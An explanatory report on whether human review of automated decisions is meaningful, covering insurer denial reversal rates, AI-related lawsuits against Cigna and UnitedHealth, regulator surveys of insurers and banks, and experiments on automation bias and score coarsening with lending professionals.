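Nobody has published a count of how often doctors at Cigna or UnitedHealth refused to sign a denial. The closest public substitute is how often insurers reverse their denials on appeal. Critics find those figures damning because if a second reviewer usually disagrees with the first about the same patient, the first may have barely looked.

### How often insurers reverse denials

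KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the newest figures for Medicare Advantage. Insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. In 2023 insurers denied 6.4% of 49.8 million requests, and the results on appeal were almost the same.

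High reversal rates predate the current wave of AI. Between 2014 and 2016, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the federal health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General.

The same office examined requests for nursing care after a hospital stay in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. People appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. The overturn rate was 97% for appealed denials issued by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict.

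Marketplace insurers reverse a smaller share of appealed denials. KFF found that in 2024 they denied about 85 million in-network claims, patients appealed roughly 0.3% of those denials, and the insurers upheld 66% of the denials appealed. A high reversal rate doesn't prove that the first review was careless, because by the same reasoning this low rate would prove that marketplace insurers review claims carefully, which few critics would accept. Insurers also attribute few of these denials to a lack of medical necessity.

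### The figures in the two lawsuits

Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* reports the Cigna plaintiffs' claim that the company overturned about 80% of the denials its customers appealed. The figure probably comes from a May 2023 letter to Cigna by Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. According to ProPublica, she wrote that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. PxDx, by contrast, handles bills after treatment, and the plaintiffs belonged to employer plans. McMorris Rodgers only raised the possibility that the figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial business.

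In the UnitedHealth suit, the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that insurers or administrative law judges reverse over 90% of denials, and calls this a 90% error rate for nH Predict. It makes the allegation "upon information and belief", which lawyers write when their clients believe something but can't yet document it. It doesn't give the number of appeals or any dates, or separate denials that involved nH Predict from the rest. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the figure and says it appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

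The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches a judge. If so, reversals at that level are weak evidence that the denials were wrong, because nobody defended them. Several of the plaintiffs lost their own appeals. Glennette Kell, whose leg was immobilised after surgery, won her first appeal to an outside reviewer in September 2023 and lost the next one two weeks later. In the complaint, the plaintiffs also treat the denials that survived appeal as wrongful. They may be right, but then the result of an appeal can't be the test of whether a denial was wrong.

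Both complaints say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. In the UnitedHealth complaint, this number comes from KFF's data on marketplace plans in 2021. But that suit is about Medicare Advantage, where the rate is more than 50 times as high.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 80. Assume for now that every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was right. Nobody has checked the other 900 denials, so the 80% reversal rate is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 8% (80 mistakes, if those 900 were all right) to 98% (980 mistakes, if they were all wrong).

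The table applies the same calculation and generous assumption about appeals to the published figures. The hospital figures come from the inspector general's companion report on June 2024, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

| Type of decision | Requests or claims denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
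|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Marketplace plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

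Ranking reviews by reversal rate can put them in the wrong order. Insurers denied 120 of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility and later reversed about 21 of those denials. They denied 540 of every 1,000 requests for a rehabilitation hospital and later reversed about 72. The rehabilitation reviews have less than half the reversal rate but more than three times as many reversals per request.

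Across 19 insurers, about 17% of initial nursing-facility denials were overturned, since people appealed only 18% of them. Two senators overlooked the unappealed denials when they wrote, in a 2026 letter to Humana, that "almost all" of the initial denials were overturned. The letter appears in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

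### Why appeals succeed

Appealed denials aren't a random sample of all denials. A doctor's office that knows Medicare's rules will tend to appeal the denials it expects to win, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate for all denials. But some people with strong cases never appeal because they are too ill or don't know they can.

An appeal may also bring new evidence. KFF notes that a reversal could mean the original request lacked the documents needed to justify the service. If a surgeon's office forgets to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, both the denial and the reversal can be correct.

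Or the insurer may simply concede the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, its quality score from Medicare. KFF suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to concede them. This could explain some of the gap between types of care. In traditional Medicare, the average stay costs $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, so insurers have more reason to defend a denial of hospital care. Policies on appeals may also differ between companies. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that individual insurers overturned anywhere from 14% to 86% of appealed denials for rehabilitation hospitals.

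The 97% reversal rate for nursing facilities is harder to explain by selection alone, because patients and doctors would have to pick winning cases almost perfectly. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials. An appeals office that grants nearly every appeal is hardly testing the cases, so the second review may be a rubber stamp whether or not the first was. Either way, the initial denials delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average.

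The 97% figure covers requests to enter a nursing facility, whereas most of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit complain that UnitedHealth ended a stay too soon. It also dates from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says staff stopped running nH Predict reports for such requests a year earlier. The figure is evidence of a problem with naviHealth's first reviews, but it doesn't support the lawsuit's 90% and can't serve as an error rate for the program.

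### What the Senate investigation adds

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay at about three times their overall denial rate. Humana denied such requests at more than 16 times its overall rate.

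The documents show that in early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that made reviews faster and increased denials. Minutes of an internal meeting attributed the increase to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". If so, the software had helped reviewers catch requests that their colleagues should have refused. The staff report is sceptical of the insurers' motives, but a rising denial rate is consistent with either explanation, and choosing between them would require checking the patients' files.

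In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group met to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer with such a tool could approve the cases it expected to lose and keep denying the rest. Its reversal rate would fall, though the remaining denials would be no more accurate than before. A regulator that judged insurers by reversal rates would reward the insurer for that drop.

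### Re-reviewing denials at random

Reviewing a random sample of denials again avoids most of these problems. Suppose independent doctors re-decided 200 of the insurer's 1,000 denials, chosen at random whether or not anyone had appealed them, and would have approved 26. The best estimate would then be that 130 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. The true number would probably lie between about 90 and 170, a far narrower range than 80 to 980.

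For its 2022 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. After it dropped ineligible cases, 430 remained. Coding experts checked each one against the coverage and billing rules, and physicians read the medical records in the 162 cases that depended on medical necessity. The office estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests and 18% of the denied payment requests had met the rules. At that pace, the 15 insurers would wrongly deny about 85,000 prior authorization requests a year.

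In the same year, people appealed 7.5% of prior authorization denials across Medicare Advantage, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials, according to KFF. The two sources don't cover exactly the same denials, but combining them gives a rough estimate that out of 1,000 denials, about 130 were wrong, people appealed 75, and insurers reversed about 60. The reversal rate among appealed denials was therefore about six times the error rate among all denials.

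If all 60 reversals corrected real mistakes, people appealed 60 of the 130 wrong denials but only 15 of the 870 right ones, which would make them about 27 times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one. Doctors' offices do choose which denials to appeal, but they are unlikely to select that accurately, so some of the reversals probably came from new documents or from insurers conceding. Even if every reversal did correct a mistake, appeals would have left more than half of the wrong denials in place.

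The audit has its own weaknesses. The reviewers knew that the insurer had refused each request and began with the rule it had cited, which may have influenced them. A physician could decide alone that care was unnecessary, but if the physician thought it necessary, a panel of three had to agree. This probably lowered the estimate. The reviewers also relied on records that the insurers supplied. The office sampled only denials, so it could not say how many requests insurers wrongly approved. It also could not say whether software had recommended the denials.

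A reviewer can examine a case carefully and still deny it wrongly. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its own criteria allowed one walking aid every five years and the patient already had a cane. Medicare had no such limit. The reviewer may have read the whole file and applied the insurer's rule correctly. Officials at CMS told the auditors that insurers could add criteria that didn't contradict Medicare's, so it wasn't clear that every denial of this kind broke the rules. Since 2024, a regulation has barred insurers from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's.

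Other cases look more like inattention. One insurer refused a Botox treatment for incontinence and asked for records of the patient's earlier treatment, which were already in the file. Another refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiation because its reviewer missed the prior authorization on record. Human errors like this one and software faults caused most of the wrong payment denials in the sample. In one case, a program was supposed to send certain physical therapy claims to a person but instead picked the wrong tax number for the clinic and denied payment. The insurer discovered the fault only when the auditors asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other claims.

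## Regulators' examinations, surveys and interviews: what firms say reviewers do

The inspector general's auditors had to open patients' files to find out whether denials were right. Regulators more often ask firms to describe their review process, which is easier. The answers cover hundreds of companies, few of which report letting software make important decisions alone. But a firm can describe its process accurately without knowing whether its reviewers ever change the software's decisions.

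### American health insurers

In October 2024, insurance regulators from 16 states sent a questionnaire to large health insurers, using their legal powers to examine how companies behave. KFF and Mello and colleagues cite this survey's figures on AI use. Ninety-three companies took part, and NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* lists the questions and answers.

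One question asked each company to divide its algorithms into four groups by level of human involvement. The averages below are calculated from the published counts for 84 companies, each weighted equally.

| Role of the software | Average share of a company's algorithms | Companies that reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Automation: it acts without human intervention | 3% | 54 |
| Augmentation: it suggests an answer to a person, who decides | 31% | 27 |
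| Support: it provides information but suggests no decision | 45% | 19 |
| Other | 21% | 66 |

Only three companies listed more than 5% of their algorithms under automation. These percentages count algorithms, not decisions, so a program that approves a million requests a year counts the same as one that the marketing department uses once a month. One company complained about this in its reply, asking, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The replies also aren't all independent. Several companies gave identically worded answers to the open questions, presumably because they belong to the same group.

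A bigger problem is that "augmentation" describes both a doctor who reads every file and one who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds. Based on how the companies describe these programs, Cigna could classify PxDx as augmentation and UnitedHealth could classify nH Predict as support. PxDx might not have counted as AI at all, because the regulators distinguished AI from algorithms that follow fixed rules.

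The answers about prior authorization are more informative because the regulators asked separately about approvals and denials. Of the 76 companies that sell individual health plans, 52 were using AI to review requests for approval, or were planning or exploring this, including 29 that already had it in operation. For denials, the numbers were 9 and 4. Several companies said that their outside vendors may automate approvals but never denials. One vendor's software uses past requests that clinicians reviewed to estimate the probability that a new request is medically necessary, and approves it if the probability is high enough.

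If insurers follow these policies, a person makes every denial, as laws such as California's SB 1120 require. But the software still determines which patients' requests need a person's approval. If it was trained on the decisions of clinicians who were too strict with some kinds of patient, it will tend to send similar patients' requests to a reviewer, who may well be strict with them too.

A ban on automated denials also doesn't stop insurers from paying less in other ways. Eighteen companies were using, planning or exploring AI for "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the clinic billed. Their answers don't show whether a person approves each reduction.

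The regulators also asked how much humans intervened, and most replies describe policies. One company requires human review before anyone acts on the output of a project that poses a significant risk to members. Another has a "human agency standard" that sets out when a person must take part. A third company's list of possible checks includes tools that monitor how long decisions take, to detect automation bias. An outsider would want that sort of evidence, but the company gave no results.

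Neither question covered override rates or review times. Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania insurance commissioner who led the survey work, seems to have recognised this gap, since his *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) lists the "level of decision-making" among the subjects that regulators could explore next. The NAIC was less cautious in its news release, telling the public that insurers report "human oversight integrated into AI-driven decision-making".

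The 16 states had agreed not to use the answers to judge whether any company was obeying the law. This probably made the companies more candid, but it also meant they risked little by describing their review processes generously.

### British banks and insurers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed firms about AI several times. In 2024, 118 firms responded, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these were "semi-autonomous", meaning the software can make a range of decisions itself but is "designed to involve human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions". Of all uses, 2% were fully autonomous.

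A lender would fit this description if it sent only applicants with borderline scores to an underwriter and automatically refused everyone who scored lower. The label doesn't show how many applicants reach a person or what happens when they do.

Firms also told the regulators how they check that their models work. The most common measures were accuracy and related statistics, which 88% of firms using AI reported, followed by operational efficiency and model stability. These measures mostly describe the software, so a bank could know how often its model is right without knowing whether its underwriters improve on it. The regulators published no override rates or review times, which would help show whether they do.

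The survey is more useful on who is accountable for the results. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 72% hold executives accountable, 64% developers and data scientists, and 57% the staff who use the software. Most firms named three or more people or bodies. On paper, then, the reviewer is not the only one held responsible, but people who share responsibility can blame each other. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they use, and 46% said they understood it partially, mostly because they buy models from outside suppliers. An executive accountable for a model that the firm only partly understands may have little more control over its mistakes than the reviewer does.

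The regulators published a new survey on 26 October 2026 that included questions about AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version. Firms could report more than one kind of agent. Among those 105, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

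About twice as many firms had agents that act within rules as had agents that stop to ask permission. People write the rules, but they may never see the individual cases. Cigna described a similar arrangement when it argued that the medical judgment went into its coverage policies. Both arrangements are weak when a customer is an exception to the rule.

Both surveys report a figure of 2%, but in 2024 it was a share of AI uses and in 2026 it was a share of firms, or about two companies out of 105. Comparing the two figures therefore can't establish whether firms have given software more freedom. The regulators also warned that differences in the respondents and scope of the surveys limit comparisons.

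For now, agents seem to play a small part in the decisions that matter most to borrowers and claimants. No more than 9% of firms expected to use them, even within a year, for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. These figures may make firms look somewhat better than they are. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) notes that the survey was voluntary, and a firm with weak controls had less reason to fill in the long version. Even so, only about half of the firms that filled it in reported ongoing monitoring, though 94% had company-wide AI policies or standards.

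Some firms doubt that individual review can last. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at meetings with regulators said AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and that several wanted more emphasis on testing and on limits to what a whole system can do. Firms would save money on reviewers if regulators agreed, but they are also well placed to know how many cases a reviewer has to get through.

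### South Africa

South Africa's two main financial regulators, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority and the Prudential Authority, surveyed firms about AI in 2024. According to a blog post by Hlophe, several institutions told them it was hard to keep human judgment genuine when algorithms handle far more cases than people can. This admission is unusual, but it is second-hand and doesn't show how common or severe the problem is.

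In a post, Hlophe describes a reviewer with 847 credit decisions to check before the end of the day. That would allow about 34 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Hlophe presents this as everyday reality but gives no source for the number, so it is better treated as an illustration.

Its proposals for supervisors are more useful. If a lender claims that people review its AI's decisions, Hlophe wants the supervisor to ask for the override rate, check whether the reviewer gets reasons in plain language, and find out whether a quota makes proper review impossible. Hlophe goes too far in arguing that someone who agrees with the machine 99.9% of the time is submitting to it, because a careful reviewer of very accurate software might agree almost that often. The question about quotas avoids this problem, because a supervisor can calculate the time available for each case without knowing how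 accurate the software is.

### What interviews with German banks add

Interviews allow follow-up questions that questionnaires don't. One credit risk expert told HIIG that banks have to use a rating system, but "at the end of the day, it's humans who make the decision". Under the traffic-light system, however, humans decide only the unclear, yellow cases and the occasional exception. In a survey, the bank might well have reported only that humans make its lending decisions.

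The risk analysts who decide the yellow cases appear to have real authority. They examine each case individually, often with many years of experience, and can depart from the standard assessment, for example when an applicant could offer property as security. A yellow light also gives them no clear answer to copy, so they may be less prone to automation bias than a doctor whose screen shows a proposed denial. McLaughlin and Spiess suggested withholding recommendations in borderline cases for much the same reason.

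The front-desk staff, who hear the applicant's explanation, have no such authority over clear results. The parents on parental leave got a manual review because their adviser happened to discuss the case with a caseworker. Another adviser might have accepted the first answer, and there would be no record that an override had been possible.

HIIG also found that no person or institution had a complete view of the automated process. A credit bureau calculates a score, the bank feeds it into its own model, and an employee sees the result, often without enough information about how the system works. This makes it hard to say who should answer for a wrong refusal. HIIG asked who is responsible for oversight and for the quality of decisions, but its findings show who decides much more clearly than who bears the consequences.

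HIIG mostly recommends training, better internal communication and clearer screens. It also recommends extending Germany's anti-discrimination law to consumer credit and shifting the burden of proof to the lender. Shifting the burden of proof could matter more than the training, because a bank that had to justify a refusal would need to know what its reviewer had considered.

The study relies on what people in the industry told the researchers, so it can't show how often analysts approve yellow cases or whether the borrowers repay. Those accounts may also leave out routine cases, because people tend to remember the ones where they helped someone.

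### Allstate and the Colossus examination

Examiners can demand a company's records as well as ask questions. A well-known example concerns Colossus, a program that car insurers use to value injury claims. An adjuster enters details of the injuries and treatment, and the program recommends a settlement range. Before using it, an insurer has to "tune" it with sample claims so that its ranges reflect what the company thinks injuries are worth.

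State insurance regulators jointly examined how Allstate, one of the largest American car insurers, used Colossus. The company settled for $10 million in October 2010. The regulators found that Allstate had not tuned the program consistently across its regions, but they did not find that it had systematically underpaid claims. Allstate agreed to supervise the tuning more closely, choose the sample claims by a uniform method, and tell claimants that it might use Colossus.

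These terms dealt mainly with the software and its managers. The adjuster's freedom to depart from the recommended range also matters, but it gives claimants limited protection if the range is wrong. Suppose a claim is worth $20,000 and a badly tuned program recommends $12,000 to $15,000. An adjuster who offers $16,500 has gone 10% above the top of the range and still underpaid the claimant by $3,500. If most adjusters start from the recommended range, correcting the tuning could help more people than encouraging overrides.

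To learn whether adjusters could really use their own judgment, examiners would need the recommended range and the final payment for a large sample of claims. If payments clustered just below the top of the range and almost none exceeded it, adjusters were probably treating the top as a limit, whatever the manual's instructions on judgment. Some clustering would have a different cause, since claimants' lawyers who know about the program may push for the maximum.

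State regulators have since surveyed insurers about newer claims tools. Hilton, in *NAIC survey*, reports that 193 car insurers answered questions about AI, and that claims handling was the most common use, ahead of marketing and fraud detection. Claims are therefore the obvious place for examiners to look next, but a survey can't replace the payment records.

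## Controlled experiments with lending professionals

Examiners can study only the decisions that reviewers made, and they seldom know which were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can show similar people the same kinds of files with and without a recommendation, and can choose cases whose outcome they already know. They can then compare a reviewer's decisions with what the software would have decided alone.

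Much of the early evidence on automation bias came from simulated cockpits. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a set of gauges, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid gave no alert for a problem, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid wrongly prompted students to act, they did so about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. In a later experiment, students who expected to have to justify their accuracy made fewer of these mistakes.

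Twenty years later, Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested risk scores by asking online workers to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial and whether borrowers would repay. Seeing a score improved the workers' predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone and couldn't judge how accurate the score was. Green later drew on results like these to argue against oversight rules. An obvious objection is that students and online workers don't make such decisions for a living, and professionals might do better.

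### The European Commission's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested 1,411 professionals who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* how these professionals chose between applicants for loans or jobs.

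The applicants were real people whose behaviour the researchers had already measured. In February 2023, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance in a job. They also played a trust game, which stood in for repaying a loan. Each borrower received 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and could then send back any amount from 0 to 300. Borrowers sent back 108 points on average.

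The researchers trained software on these results to grade applicants. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no advice, 474 saw grades from the fair version and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades how their version worked, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned a bonus based on how much one of their chosen applicants had sent back, and recruiters earned one based on how many sums one of theirs had got right. The bonuses averaged about €4.40 for bankers and €6 for recruiters.

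The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the software graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the software, whichever version they had. People with advice earned no more than people without it. They followed the generic version as often as the fair one, so the warning had no visible effect, but they followed the advice so little that a warning had little room to reduce it.

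The advice still changed who got the loans and jobs. Without it, the professionals favoured women over men with otherwise similar characteristics. The fair version removed this bias, and the generic version reversed it. The fair version did not reduce bias by nationality, and professionals given the generic version discriminated against Italians.

People can disregard most of the advice and still end up discriminating in the direction it favours, because small changes add up if they all point the same way. Suppose that, in 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, people on their own would choose the woman 520 times. If biased software changes 50 of those decisions, or one in 20, always in the man's favour, the woman is chosen 470 times and the group now favours men. Someone who looked only at how often people disagreed with the software would probably miss this.

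The professionals' own preferences also predicted their choices, with either version of the software and without any. The researchers had asked the professionals which kinds of applicant they favoured before they made any choices. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones.

The researchers also tested whether fair software could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. The full report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an employer who will hire a woman over a man only if she is at least 2 points better. The woman would produce work of quality 7 and the man work of quality 6. With perfect software, the employer sees the true gap of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer has to guess, and might rate her at 8 and him at 5, and hire her. The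 experiment showed no sign of this effect, as people's preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without advice.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a model of lending. Borrowers in the trust game always had the money to repay, so the game measured their willingness to share it more than their creditworthiness. The main results also combine bankers and recruiters. The researchers did not test the software on a separate group of applicants, so its advice may have looked better than it would be for new applicants.

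### Why ignoring advice is a different failure

Overseers followed the fair and unfair software equally often, and did not follow either version much. The Joint Research Centre's public summaries of the study stress different parts of this result, so they can seem to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow unfair software as fair software. "Largely ignored" is slightly too strong, since a better grade still raised an applicant's chances after the researchers accounted for the applicant's other characteristics.

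Gaudeul and colleagues describe what they found as algorithm aversion and reject the rubber-stamping interpretation, which a reader might reach from the later summary alone. Reviewers who ignore the software replace its mistakes with their own, rather than passing them all on as a rubber stamp would.

Suppose the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who ignores it is right 70% of the time, whether the software is right or wrong. The reviewer fixes 70 of the software's errors but wrongly overrides 270 of its 900 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 300. The 34% override rate would reassure anyone who takes frequent overrides as proof of real judgment. The reviewer is exercising judgment, but it is less accurate than the software's.

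An applicant whom the software wrongly refused would still prefer this reviewer to a rubber stamp, because she has a 70% chance of getting the loan. But the larger group whom the software judged correctly is worse off. More time and more freedom to disagree might help a reviewer who signs everything, but they could make things worse when the reviewer already disagrees too often. That reviewer needs to learn when the software is more reliable than their own judgment.

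Individual interviews and small-group workshops with thirteen volunteers from the group suggest some reasons why the professionals ignored the advice. The volunteers generally liked AI and were happy to use it to analyse data, but they were less willing to let it guide a decision, and least willing to let it judge soft information such as how someone came across in an interview. They thought they could assess individual cases better than the software. In this experiment they had little basis for that confidence, because they never met the applicants, and even the interview score came from a questionnaire.

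They also complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the software had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they tended to side with the company, and they showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the whole group, but their siding with the company matters for oversight rules, because a reviewer who sees their job as representing the bank is unlikely to correct a discriminatory bank policy.

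### Calibrated coarsening

If reviewers give too little weight to good advice, a lender could try presenting it differently. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing an exact risk score with a few broad categories. Hiding the exact score can improve the decisions of an underwriter who combines it poorly with their own opinion, though it wouldn't help a perfectly rational one.

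Suppose an underwriter estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from the file, while software gives its own estimate as a score from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the score is accurate and already reflects everything relevant in the file. If approving an applicant who would default costs as much as rejecting one who would repay, the best policy is to approve everyone who scores above 50. But the underwriter gives their own estimate a weight of 60% and the score a weight of 40%.

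Now suppose the software shows only whether the score is above 50, and the underwriter knows that scores above 50 average 80. The table shows three invented applicants, all of whom the underwriter should approve.

| Applicant | Underwriter's estimate | Software's score | Combined estimate with the exact score | Combined estimate with "above 50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 55% | 43%, deny | 53%, approve |
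| B | 35% | 90% | 57%, approve | 53%, approve |
| C | 25% | 95% | 53%, approve | 47%, deny |

Applicant A gains because the message groups her with much stronger applicants. Applicant B gets the loan either way. Applicant C loses because only his exceptional score could have overcome the underwriter's doubts. The change helps overall if there are more applicants like A than like C.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also show mathematically that, under certain conditions, the best single cut-off is close to the score at which someone relying on the software alone would switch from denying to approving. That score is 50 only if the two kinds of error cost the same. For the invented bank described earlier, which earns $500 on a good loan and loses $5,000 on a default, the switch would come at a repayment chance of about 91%.

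About 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States joined an experiment in late 2024, and 149 completed it. They had worked in lending for an average of 12 years. Each judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, which had records of whether the borrowers repaid on time. After ten practice cases, they decided ten cases under each of five conditions, in random order, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision.

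| How the decision was made | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Approving everyone | 66% |
| Specialist alone | 68% |
| Specialist with the exact score | 70% |
| Specialist told whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Specialist told whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Specialist told whether the score was above 70 | 67% |
| Software alone | 82% |

The cut-off at 50 raised accuracy by 4 percentage points over the exact score and by 6 over no software. Given the margin of error, the gain over the exact score could be from about 1 to 7 points. The estimated gain fell to about 3 points when the researchers allowed for some applications being harder than others. The specialists took about 43 seconds per case, about 3 seconds less than with the exact score. The gain in accuracy came mainly from fewer wrongful denials, especially when the specialist was unsure about the applicant.

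The other cut-offs didn't help, which suggests that simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain. With a cut-off at 70, for example, an applicant who scores 60 and should get the loan is in the same group as those who score 10, and the message "below 70" pushes the specialist towards refusing both.

The specialists did best in this experiment when the message led them to agree with the software more often. Nothing in the files gave them an advantage over the software, so a rubber stamp would have beaten them all on average, with 82% correct. Coarsening therefore made review less harmful to accuracy, but still not worthwhile. If a real underwriter had learned something important in a phone call, a message that made them more likely to follow the software could also make them more likely to disregard what they had learned.

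Coarsening gives borderline cases a firm yes or no, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess would withhold the recommendation for them. Before redesigning the screen, a bank would need to know whether its reviewers underrate good advice or are afraid to use their own good information.

The evidence for coarsening is thin. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested only two-category messages, so their result doesn't show whether the three colours of a German bank's traffic-light system improve decisions. They also cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which categories did no better than exact scores. The best format may also vary from person to person. Compared with working alone, men in the lending experiment gained 9.5 points from the cut-off at 50, while women gained 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a format for each specialist would add another 2.5 points. *Optimising Signals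 in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) is the registry entry for a follow-up trial of this approach with 200 to 300 lending staff. It was last updated in May 2025 and contains no results.

### Do people and software do better together?

In the lending experiment, people made slightly better decisions with the software than without it, but worse decisions than the software made alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found the same pattern. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways.

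People with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (0.23). This second gap was slightly larger (0.27) for tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan reviewer does.

A bank deciding whether to buy software for its underwriters should compare their decisions with and without it. A legislator who wants to know whether mandatory review makes decisions more accurate should compare underwriters using the software with the software alone. A firm can truthfully report that AI has made its reviewers more accurate even if the AI would be more accurate without them.

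People and AI together beat either alone, by 0.46, when people were better at the task to begin with, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

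That complicates the case for requiring human oversight because, as Bainbridge pointed out, firms automate what machines do better. When machines do better, the average experimental result suggests that adding a reviewer makes decisions less accurate. But results varied widely across experiments, so the average doesn't show whether a particular bank's reviewers help.

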